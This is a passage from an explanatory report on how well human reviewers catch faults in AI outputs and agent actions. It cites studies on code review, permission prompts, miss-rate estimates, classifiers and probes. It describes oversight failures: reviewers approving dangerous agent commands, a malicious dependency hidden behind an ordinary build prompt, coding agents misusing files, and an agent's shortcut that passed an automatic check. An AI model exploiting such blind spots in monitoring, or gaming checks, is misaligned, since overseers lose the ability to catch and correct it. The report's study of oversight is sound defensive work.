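A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that one correct solution was enough to end it. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for the difficulty of each task, but the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people.

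Another reason for doubt is that participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in a round resolved about 39% of silent defects. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should have returned to about that level instead of dropping to 9%. The 9% figure is probably partly due to chance.

The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the team chose, since participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Two-thirds of the agent's initial solutions contained a defect, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than users of a mature coding agent. But the exercises were short, and some participants considered them unimportant, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work.

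People miss small errors outside programming too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants supervised an agent that operated a computer for them. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at adding a pizza to an online shopping cart, and in five of ten and ten of twelve attempts at the other two tasks. These figures depend on how often the agent went wrong as well as how often the person noticed, so they aren't miss rates. Participants also often changed their idea of a correct result as they worked. The study has no comparison of early and late work that could isolate the effect of time on task.

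### Rising approval in code review

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents submitted to public software projects between January and July 2025. Each of the 400 reviewers had given at least ten reviews. On average, reviewers approved 30.5% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. About half of them approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change.

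The dataset doesn't record which pull requests contained defects, so these approvals can't be counted as misses. Most reviews neither approved the code nor formally requested changes, so the low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected everything else.

Yu, Liu and Zhang measured the variety of words in each comment, the information it carried, how often it referred to specific code, and whether it called for action or asked a question. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, whereas comments might have become vaguer if reviewers had begun approving from habit.

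Reviewers did write less over time, however. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which used the same reviews, found that comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, from 1.01 to 0.79, and the number of words fell by 28%. The share of reviews that formally requested changes dropped from 11.2% in the first half of their reviews to 5.6% in the second. The team thinks this pattern fits reflexive approval better than a justified increase in trust, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

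Better code could produce the same pattern. The next table uses invented figures for a reviewer who initially approves 41% of sound pull requests and 6% of faulty ones, and comments on the rest.

| | Share of pull requests that are sound | Approval of faulty ones | Overall approval | Faulty ones approved per 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 6% | 30.5% | 1.8 |
| Later, if the code improves | 87.4% | 6% | 36.6% | 0.8 |
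| Later, if the reviewer becomes less careful | 70% | 26.3% | 36.6% | 7.9 |

Overall approval rises by the same amount whether the code has improved or the reviewer has become careless. But the number of faulty pull requests that get through falls by more than half if the code has improved, and more than quadruples if the reviewer has become careless. Better code would also explain the comments, because with fewer faults, reviewers have less to comment on and fewer changes to request, while their remaining comments can be as specific as before.

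Yu, Jia and colleagues tried to rule this out. They found that approval of code written by people didn't rise in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, but the agents' code may still have improved. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. If the agents had improved, the date should have mattered. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also learn which tasks an agent handles well and give it more of those.

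The team also points out that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most were those whose comments decreased most. This would be expected anyway, because someone who approves a change usually has fewer complaints about it.

The records also don't show how long reviewers spent reading. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests were waiting longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time on each, but the data cover only the total. Both studies followed people over weeks or months, so they can't isolate the effect of time on task within a working session. Researchers would need to know how many defects turned up after approval to tell whether the code got better or the review got weaker. Yu, Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the agents may have improved and call later defect rates the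 cleanest test.

### How developers describe their approvals

Developers' accounts suggest that they often approve agents' actions with little checking. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

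People who read an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, so an organisation can't assume that its most careful code reviewers will also catch dangerous commands, some of which leave no trace in the finished code.

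Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who give agents more freedom also see or hear about more problems, since hearing about problems seems unlikely to make people careless.

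These self-reports don't measure misses. Wu and colleagues note that approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. They also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, 251 of them because respondents had finished too quickly. Removing the fast responses was a reasonable way to filter out careless or fraudulent answers, but it may also have removed some genuine developers who rush through both questionnaires and permission prompts.

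A second survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat more flattering picture. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. More than three-quarters said they took more care over requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers blocked only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, far fewer than would be expected if they had reviewed requests as these respondents said they did. The two groups were made up of different people, and the survey's respondents were thinking of their own work. Still, Dissanayake's participants were confident about code they had failed to check properly, so the respondents may not be good judges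 of their own care.

A third of the respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said they worried about the requests at first but stopped caring once they all looked alike. Others blamed deadlines. These accounts fit alert fatigue, but "over time" means a person's whole experience with agents, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of time on task. Wu and colleagues propose that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, but leave this hypothesis for others to test.

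According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. These figures come from usage records, so they don't depend on users reporting their own behavior accurately. But they measure when people choose to review, not how well they review. Switching off the checks may also carry little risk in some settings, such as an isolated test environment.

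Even a developer who reads every approval prompt can approve something harmful, because the prompt may not show what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including confirmed accidents, demonstrated attacks and known weaknesses. They judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports involved both problems. These reports can't establish a miss rate or the effect of time on task, because people seldom publish reports of commands they refused.

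Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary command that builds a program. If one of the outside packages the program relies on is malicious, the build can also read the user's private login key and change their settings. The prompt shows the same command it would show for a safe project. A reviewer therefore can't tell the two apart from the prompt (a d′ of zero), and could stop the attack only by refusing safe builds just as often.

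## Estimating how many errors a human review stage lets through

An organisation can estimate how many faults get past its reviewers from three numbers: the number of outputs they review (N), the prevalence of faults (p) and the hit rate (h). The outputs contain N × p faults on average, and reviewers miss a share 1 − h of them, so

expected misses = N × p × (1 − h).

### A day of 10,000 outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day and 0.1% of them, or 10, are faulty. If reviewers catch 70%, as Wolfe's volunteers did when 1% of pictures contained a tool, they miss an average of 3 faults a day. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, they miss an average of between 8 and 9. If faults occur at random, a team that averages 3 misses a day will still miss none on about one day in 20, so a single day without misses is weak evidence of how well the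 team reviews.

At 30 seconds per output, the review takes about 83 hours of work a day. If each person can manage six hours of careful reading a day, the organisation needs 14 reviewers. Each would read about 700 outputs a day and see no faults on about half of their working days. The organisation would pay for 12 hours of reading per fault caught at a hit rate of 70%, and 61 hours at a hit rate of 13.6%.

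Thirty seconds may be enough to review a short reply, but not the record of what an AI agent did to produce it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a team of five AI agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, one such log takes 29 minutes to read and 10,000 would take more than 4,800 hours, so an organisation with 14 reviewers can only check the final answers.

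Reviewers also flag sound outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, they send about 200 sound outputs to the next stage along with 7 real faults, so one flagged output in 30 is faulty. Checking all the flagged outputs takes another 17 hours at five minutes each. If the second stage clears a fifth of the 7 real faults, misses rise from 3 to 4.4. The h in the formula should therefore be the share of faults that the whole process stops, which may be lower than the share that the first reviewer flags.

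### How time, rarity and effort change the hit rate

The hit rate varies over the day and from one kind of output to another. Applying the formula to each batch separately and adding up the results gives a more exact estimate, which matters when faults cluster. If a software update at noon causes all 10 of the day's faults, the reviewers' hit rate in the morning has no effect on how many get through.

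Time on task probably makes a modest difference. If reviewers catch 70% of faults at first but 60% after half an hour, a drop about as large as the one in Mackworth's clock test, they then miss about 4 faults a day instead of 3. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, they would miss nearly 6 more a day than at 70%.

The rarity of faults could affect reviewers' hit rate about as much as time on task does. Wolfe's volunteers caught 93% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 70% when 1% did. If the hit rate falls by the same number of percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence, as Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment roughly suggests, it would be about 56% at a prevalence of 0.1%. This is only a rough guide, because it extends a line through two points beyond the data. On this estimate, making the AI ten times more reliable, from 1% faulty to 0.1%, would cut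 missed faults from 30 a day to about 4.4, which is a large improvement but less than tenfold.

How much effort helps depends on why reviewers miss faults. The most optimistic assumption about extra time is that a reviewer has the same chance of noticing a remaining fault in each additional second. Under this assumption, if 30% of faults are unnoticed after 30 seconds, about 55% are unnoticed after 15 seconds and 9% after a minute.

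| Time per output | Hours of review a day | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 42 | 5.5 |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 3.0 |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 0.9 |

The estimate in the last row is probably too optimistic. Many of Dissanayake's participants missed defects because they kept making checks that couldn't reveal them, and another 30 seconds of those checks would achieve little. Making people search more slowly also didn't raise detection in Wolfe's earlier experiments. Cutting the time is riskier, because reviewers will miss any fault in a passage they don't have time to read.

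### Which figures can be used for the hit rate

A usable figure comes from a study in which researchers knew which items were faulty and counted how many of them people caught. The table applies five such figures to the 10 faults in the example.

| Study | Hit rate | Share of items with a fault or target | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers searching pictures for tools (Wolfe) | 70% | 1% | 3 |
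| Radiologists reading mammograms in a clinic (Evans) | 70% | about 1% | 3 |
| People supervising an assistant's errands (Yan) | 60% | 39% | 4 |
| Programmers checking for silent defects (Dissanayake) | 39% | 33% | 6 |
| Paid testers answering permission prompts (Anthropic) | 13.6% | one prompt per session | 8.6 |

The main uncertainty is which of these studies most resembles the work in question. Sampling error matters less, since the confidence interval for the tester study only moves its result between about 8.4 and 8.8 misses. The first two rows best match trained reviewers whose whole job is to look for faults. The last row is closer to someone who answers prompts while trying to finish other work. The third and fourth rows probably understate misses when faults are rare, because faults were common in both experiments.

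A sixth figure, from a browser game in which players approved or refused a coding agent's commands, is not safe to use. ThreatCluster's *Humans Miss One-Third of Malicious AI Command Requests in Testing Game* puts the miss rate at about 34%, but it also gives 34% as the share of commands that were threats, and one of the two may well be a mistake.

Approval rates can't be used to estimate how many errors reviewers miss. If reviewers approve 97% of the 10,000 outputs, they flag 300. Those 300 might include all 10 faults or none, so the hit rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Override rates can't be used either, since many overrides are justified. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes tracking a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign that reviewers have become too compliant, but the rate could also fall because the agent has improved.

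The number of faults that reviewers catch isn't enough either. Since they catch N × p × h faults,

expected misses = faults caught × (1 − h)/h.

A team that catches 7 faults a day misses 3 if its hit rate is 70%, but about 44 if its hit rate is 13.6%. Most organisations have no independent measure of their hit rate, so they can't tell which case they are in.

Organizations can estimate how many errors their reviewers miss by testing them on errors the organization already knows about. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend tracking, among other things, how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they override the system and how many planted errors they detect. Only the last of these estimates the share of errors that reviewers catch.

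### Differences from radar, hospital and security work

Hit rates from older kinds of monitoring need adjusting before they apply to human review of AI outputs. The table shows the direction of each adjustment. The evidence for these adjustments is mostly indirect, because no experiment has compared these settings while keeping everything else the same.

| Feature of AI review | Effect on expected misses | Strength of evidence |
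|---|---|---|
| The output stays in view until the reviewer decides | Fewer than with radar, little change from hospital or security alerts | Moderate |
| Reviewers set their own pace, within a workload | Fewer than with radar, unless the queue forces them to hurry | Moderate |
| Reviewers seldom learn whether they were right | Unclear | Good that feedback matters, weak on the direction here |
| Faults take many forms | More than with radar or hospital alerts, perhaps similar to security | Moderate but indirect |
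| Reviewers can often test an output | Fewer than with radar, if the test suits the fault | Weak |
| A false alarm may cost only a second look | Fewer than in hospital or security work | Sound in theory, little direct evidence |

The adjustment for duration applies only to estimates from radar or clock tests. The pictures and mammograms behind the 70% figure also stayed in view, so that figure already includes any benefit from staying in view. An agent's mistake may also be visible only in a part of its work that the reviewer doesn't read. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible after a median gap of about two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. An AI model annotated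 the runs, and the study covers agents rather than human reviewers, but it gives a reason to doubt that reading only the end of a record is enough.

Reviewers' control over their own pace is less of an advantage than it first appears. Doctors and security analysts also decide how long to spend on each alert, but the number of alerts limits their choice. In Sawyer's network-monitoring experiment, people found far fewer signals when updates came twice as fast. Adding AI agents can easily create this pressure, because it increases output without adding reviewers.

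The effect of feedback is hard to predict, because it prevented a decline in Mackworth's clock test but made people less willing to report targets in searches where targets were rare. Reviewers of AI outputs get little feedback. Radar crews and security analysts often worked without it too, while a hospital can at least compare overridden alerts with patients' records.

Radar operators looked for one kind of blip, and doctors reading a drug alert are told which problem to judge. Reviewers of AI outputs often have to work out for themselves what might be wrong, as security analysts do when attackers change their methods. Few people would think to look for some faults. In 26 of the 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues used, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Players of the Airport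 Scanner game missed most of the rarest kinds of item, so a hit rate measured on common faults may be far too high for unusual ones.

A test helps a reviewer only if it can fail when the output is wrong. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average the results for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the scientists found the mistake only when they reviewed the procedure. Radar operators had no such way to test a blip, but the example shows that a passed test can also give a reviewer false confidence.

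Reviewers should flag outputs more readily when a false alarm does little harm. A doctor who heeds a false alert may withhold a drug that the patient needs, and an analyst who blocks harmless activity may interrupt a business, but a reviewer who questions an AI-written summary may only cause someone to read it again. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 in the earlier example, the best criterion at 0.1% prevalence lets through 3.7 faults a day if a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 1.1 if it is 1,000 times as harmful. But the second criterion raises daily false alarms from about 150 to 1,070. Checking 1,070 alarms at five minutes each would take 89 hours, longer than the first review.

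These adjustments can't be combined into a precise correction to the 70% figure. Rarer and more varied faults would increase misses, while useful tests and reviewers who flag readily would reduce them. Three misses a day is therefore plausible for a well-staffed team of specialists, but an organisation shouldn't assume it without measuring.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026 and published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and reject its outputs, and stop it. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article doesn't set a hit rate or a maximum workload.

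A regulator couldn't decide from this wording alone whether missing 3 faults out of 10 is acceptable. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, even a hit rate of 13.6% is somewhat effective, since it reduces the faults that get through from 10 to 8.6. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm each fault causes. Missing three wrongly rejected benefit claims a day might be unacceptable, while three clumsy summaries are only a nuisance.

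The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a weak safeguard if awareness doesn't change what people do, and the developers in Wu's survey who had heard of problems with agents reported less careful review. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. The example supports the point about context, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias will still miss more faults with 15 seconds per output than with 30.

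Article 14 comes closer to a performance requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of false matches get past both when each person catches 70%, and about 75% do when each catches 13.6%. The real figures would probably be higher, because a close lookalike may fool both people. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under the law.

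None of these duties applies yet. Under the July 2026 amendments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and emotion recognition. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

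The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. By then, standards bodies had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Those standards could eventually include methods for testing whether oversight works.

### Whether users carry too much of the burden

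Two 2026 papers argue that developers and employers leave too much of the oversight to users. Passi and Singh say that users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped to cause. They argue that users need to understand the system, see what it is doing, be able to control it and have time to intervene. In their view, builders concentrate on ways to intervene, such as approval prompts and pause buttons, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden falls almost entirely on users. Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so they don't support the argument independently.

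The formula partly supports their argument, because the developer largely determines how often the AI is wrong and what the reviewer can see, and the employer determines how many outputs each reviewer must read. A reviewer with 700 outputs a day would need almost 12 hours to spend a minute on each, so the reviewer can't just decide to be more thorough. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and, if the work exceeds it, slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

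Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve outputs that are confident and easy to skim, developers treat those approvals as signs of success, and training then produces more such outputs. This is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. Much of their evidence is about people who use AI to write or solve problems, and doesn't measure how many faults experienced overseers miss.

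They also answer three objections, the first being that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise, often faster than the person can follow. Still, Dissanayake's participants caught more defects after seeing the results of their first round, which suggests that people can adapt if they find out what they missed.

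The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule. Their reply is convincing because the reading alone can take longer than the time available.

The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that users' approval is a poor guide to whether an output is safe. But the objection is partly right about the number of misses. In the rough estimate above, a tenfold drop in the fault rate cut misses by about 85%, even though reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults.

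### The case for keeping human review

These critics don't want to remove people. Passi and Singh think human oversight will always be necessary because agents will sometimes misread a goal or carry it out badly, however reliable they become. Gaube and colleagues note that many fields regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. People can also judge things that an automatic check may not be able to assess, such as what a user meant by a vague request.

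How much human reviewers add to an automatic check depends on which faults they catch. If a machine checker performed as well on the example's outputs as Anthropic's classifier did on the dangerous commands, it would let through 1.1 of the 10 faults a day. Reviewers who caught what the testers caught would spend 83 hours a day reading and stop only one more fault every two and a half weeks. Specialists who caught 70% of the faults that the machine missed would stop about three every four days. An organisation therefore needs to know what share of the faults left after the automatic check its reviewers catch, and those faults may be unusually hard for people to spot too.

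Automatic checkers also have weaknesses, and fixing one can create another. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

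In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks hidden in the content an agent reads. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage from a miss whether a person or a classifier does the checking.

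## Measures that keep detection up

### Rest and rotation

Mackworth's subjects kept detecting signals at a steady rate when two of them alternated half-hour shifts, but this requires two people per post. Later research has mostly tested shorter pauses. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual experiment. One group works for 20 to 40 minutes without stopping, another gets breaks of one to five minutes, and the researchers check whether the second group's performance falls more slowly. Some of these experiments use rapid mental arithmetic instead of a search for rare signals, and workplace studies mostly ask people how tired they feel. Schumann and colleagues think the field still can't answer fundamental questions about rest.

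The kind of break seems to matter less than having one. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* compared rest with exercise during a sustained-attention task and found that both restored vigilance to a similar degree. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments, in which looking at images of nature did not restore attention significantly more than the control conditions. But Schumann and colleagues don't count a pause as rest if the person has to stay alert during it, so a programmer who watches an agent work until the next permission prompt is not having a break. Moving a reviewer to a second queue that needs the same watchfulness may not help much either, though these experiments didn't test it.

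In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs a day, five minutes of rest after every half-hour of reading would add about 14 paid hours a day. If the hit rate would otherwise fall from 70% to 60%, the breaks would help reviewers catch at most one more fault a day. The organisation already pays for 12 hours of reading per fault caught, so the added cost isn't unreasonable. But the English mammogram readers found no measurably larger share of cancers after a break, and experienced reviewers who set their own pace may gain just as little.

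### Telling people how well they are doing

Feedback might slow the decline without time off. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested this with 595 students who watched for a zero among Ds and backward Ds. A character appeared for 40 milliseconds about once a second, and one in six was a zero. The task lasted nine minutes and had five blocks. For ten seconds after each block, about half the students saw an accuracy score and the others saw only a countdown, so both groups had the same rest.

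Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. On the fitted trend lines, the hit rate dropped by about 13 percentage points over the task without feedback and by about 2 points with it. Part of the difference came from the feedback group improving after it saw its first score. With the first block left out, the effect of feedback on the decline was less than half as large but still significant. In a second experiment, 99 students did the task for 18 minutes. Feedback again slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The hit rate fell by about 23 points without feedback and 7 points with it.

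These results are hard to explain with resource depletion theory. A score on a screen can't refill a supply of mental energy. People who see it might use more of their supply and perform better throughout, but the two groups should still decline at the same rate. Robison and colleagues conclude that people without feedback still had the capacity and were directing some of it elsewhere. A defender of depletion could reply that detection suffers only when attention drops below some level, and that feedback keeps attention above that level while the supply runs down. Robison and colleagues suggest testing this by varying how demanding the task is. Eighteen minutes is too short to show whether feedback would still work in the fourth hour of a shift.

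The third experiment found no benefit from feedback. Its 281 students, from a more selective university, received feedback throughout, for the first half only, or never. Detection declined by about the same amount in all three groups, which contradicted every prediction the team had registered in advance. There was less decline to prevent, since hits fell by only about one percentage point per block, compared with three in the first experiment's group without feedback. These students also scored higher on reasoning tests, and an analysis of those scores suggested that feedback had helped mainly people with lower ones. This may explain the result, but the team did the analysis only after its predictions had failed, and the universities may have differed in other ways.

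It is also unclear why feedback helps when it does. Robison and colleagues suspect that it alerts people to a decline they hadn't noticed. But they also cite older studies in which false feedback, unrelated to people's actual performance, improved performance. In another older study, asking people to rate their own performance reduced the decline about as well as objective feedback did. Self-ratings would take little effort in review work, though the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were nearly as confident after missing a defect as after finding one. Training with feedback may have a more lasting effect. Soldiers who had practised detecting improvised bombs with feedback did better on a later test without feedback than soldiers who had practised without it, although their detection still declined during the test.

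An employer who wants to copy the method needs a score that counts both misses and false alarms. Robison's team subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, so a student who never pressed the key would have scored zero. Overall accuracy would be misleading when faults are rare, because a reviewer who never flagged anything would still be right most of the time.

Real reviewers rarely learn what they missed, and in most review work an employer can give them this feedback only by planting faults among the items they review.

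### Probes that raise detection

Planted faults, or probes, might also help by making faults seem less rare. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Each student searched two sets of 250 ordinary displays, one of which had 50 extra displays added. For one group, the extra displays came in a single burst and half contained a T. For the other, they were scattered through the session and all contained a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T and, if it had, saw the T circled. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on ordinary displays by similar amounts. In two later experiments with scattered probes, the hit rate rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%.

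Probes helped only with the kind of target they contained. When students searched for either a T or an O and every probe contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other, possibly because the probes changed where they looked first. In a later eye-tracking experiment, students who saw probes looked first at objects that resembled the target they had met most often in the probes, but they didn't look at more objects overall. Probes with wrong figures may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice invented quotations. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find other members of that category, but they haven't tested this.

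Hits rose even when the students got no feedback after probes and couldn't tell the probes from ordinary displays. The team concluded that probes work mainly by making the target seem more common. Feedback still seemed useful for the target that appeared in only a fifth of the probes, since hits on it rose only when students had feedback.

Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and according to Peltier and Becker, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. In that experiment, as Chen and Howe (2016) describe it in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people searched 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, and the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained one. The miss rate for rare targets fell to the rate seen in the bursts. But false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so people had mainly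 become more willing to report a target. Chen and Howe add that frequent decoys also helped if they belonged to the same category as the rare target. For example, frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a gun.

Later tests of bursts with cytologists and airport screeners found an increase in sensitivity. Becker's experiments can't show whether bursts increase sensitivity or only make people more willing to report a target, because false alarms were so rare (about 2% or less) that they might not have revealed a greater willingness. The benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, which is one reason to scatter probes instead.

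The main drawback of probes is the extra reading. In Becker's first experiment, scattered probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. In a stream of 10,000 outputs a day with 10 real faults, reaching 25% would take about 3,300 probes and 28 hours of extra reading a day, while reaching 1% would take only about 90 probes and 45 minutes. If reviewers responded to the increase to 1% as they would to an increase in real faults, the earlier rough estimate implies that their hit rate would rise from about 56% to 70%, so they would catch one or two more faults a day. That would be little extra reading for the benefit, but someone would have to keep inventing realistic faults, and Becker's team did not test probes this sparse.

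### Probes that measure detection

Airports already use probes, mostly to test and train their staff. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners learn at once when they have caught one, and those whose monthly scores fall too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than screeners at airports without it. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are secret.

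Measuring detection takes fewer probes than improving it. With about 80 probes, an organisation can estimate a hit rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points either way. That is enough to assess a team as a whole, but separate estimates for 14 reviewers would take more than 1,100. The probes need to be as varied and difficult as real faults, or the estimate will be too high. Probes meant to improve detection need to be frequent and cover each important kind of fault, and reviewers should preferably get feedback on them.

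The same probes can both measure detection and keep reviewers alert. A reviewer who meets a probe every hour is probably more alert than one who meets a real fault every other day, so the measured hit rate would apply only while the probes continued. An organisation that measured 80% during a month of heavy testing and then stopped could not assume that its reviewers still caught 80%. Any organisation using probes must also be able to withdraw each one before it does harm, as Anthropic did by changing only the displayed text of a command.

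### A second reader

Chen and Howe tested whether a second reader's time would be better spent on catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. They compared two arrangements with the same workload in a laboratory imitation of breast screening. In the first, modelled on practice in the Australian state of Victoria, two people examined each image and a third settled any disagreement. In the second, one person examined each image and used the time saved to examine catch trials, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Other volunteers then checked the images that the first person had flagged.

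With targets designed to look like tumours, the catch trials probably raised the hit rate, but the false-alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity (d′) was no better than with double reading. An easier version with letters gave only weak evidence of higher sensitivity. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. Their volunteers were mostly students without medical training, and only about 14 people did the initial reading in each arrangement, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit for professionals.

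Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading mixed. In Wolfe's test, a pair of searchers missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. Suppose two people read each of the 10,000 outputs, each catches 70% of the faults, and the organisation stops any output that either flags. They would miss about one fault a day if their mistakes were unrelated, and three if they always missed the same faults. The second reading would take another 83 hours a day and could nearly double the false alarms.

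Choosing better reviewers may be cheaper than adding more. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment in which 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found all of them. In their own study, students' accuracy when targets were common correlated at 0.67 with their accuracy when targets were rare. A short test in which faults are common could therefore help an employer choose among applicants, although the evidence so far comes from people searching for letters.

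### Appeals, criticism and money

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) tested whether people find more targets when they care more about finding them. They ran five experiments with 20 people per condition, none trained to read mammograms. Targets appeared in 4% of images. In one experiment, they falsely told some people that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. Those people missed fewer cancers than a control group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms and their d′ did not change. When the false feedback also criticised their false alarms, people still raised more false alarms than the control group and missed about as many cancers.

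Signing a pledge to search carefully helped people find letters but not cancers. Reading a passage about the harm caused by wrong diagnoses reduced missed cancers without a detectable rise in false alarms. The passage takes only a minute to read, but its effect may fade if reviewers read it every morning. The groups were small, and Kunar and colleagues did not preregister their analysis.

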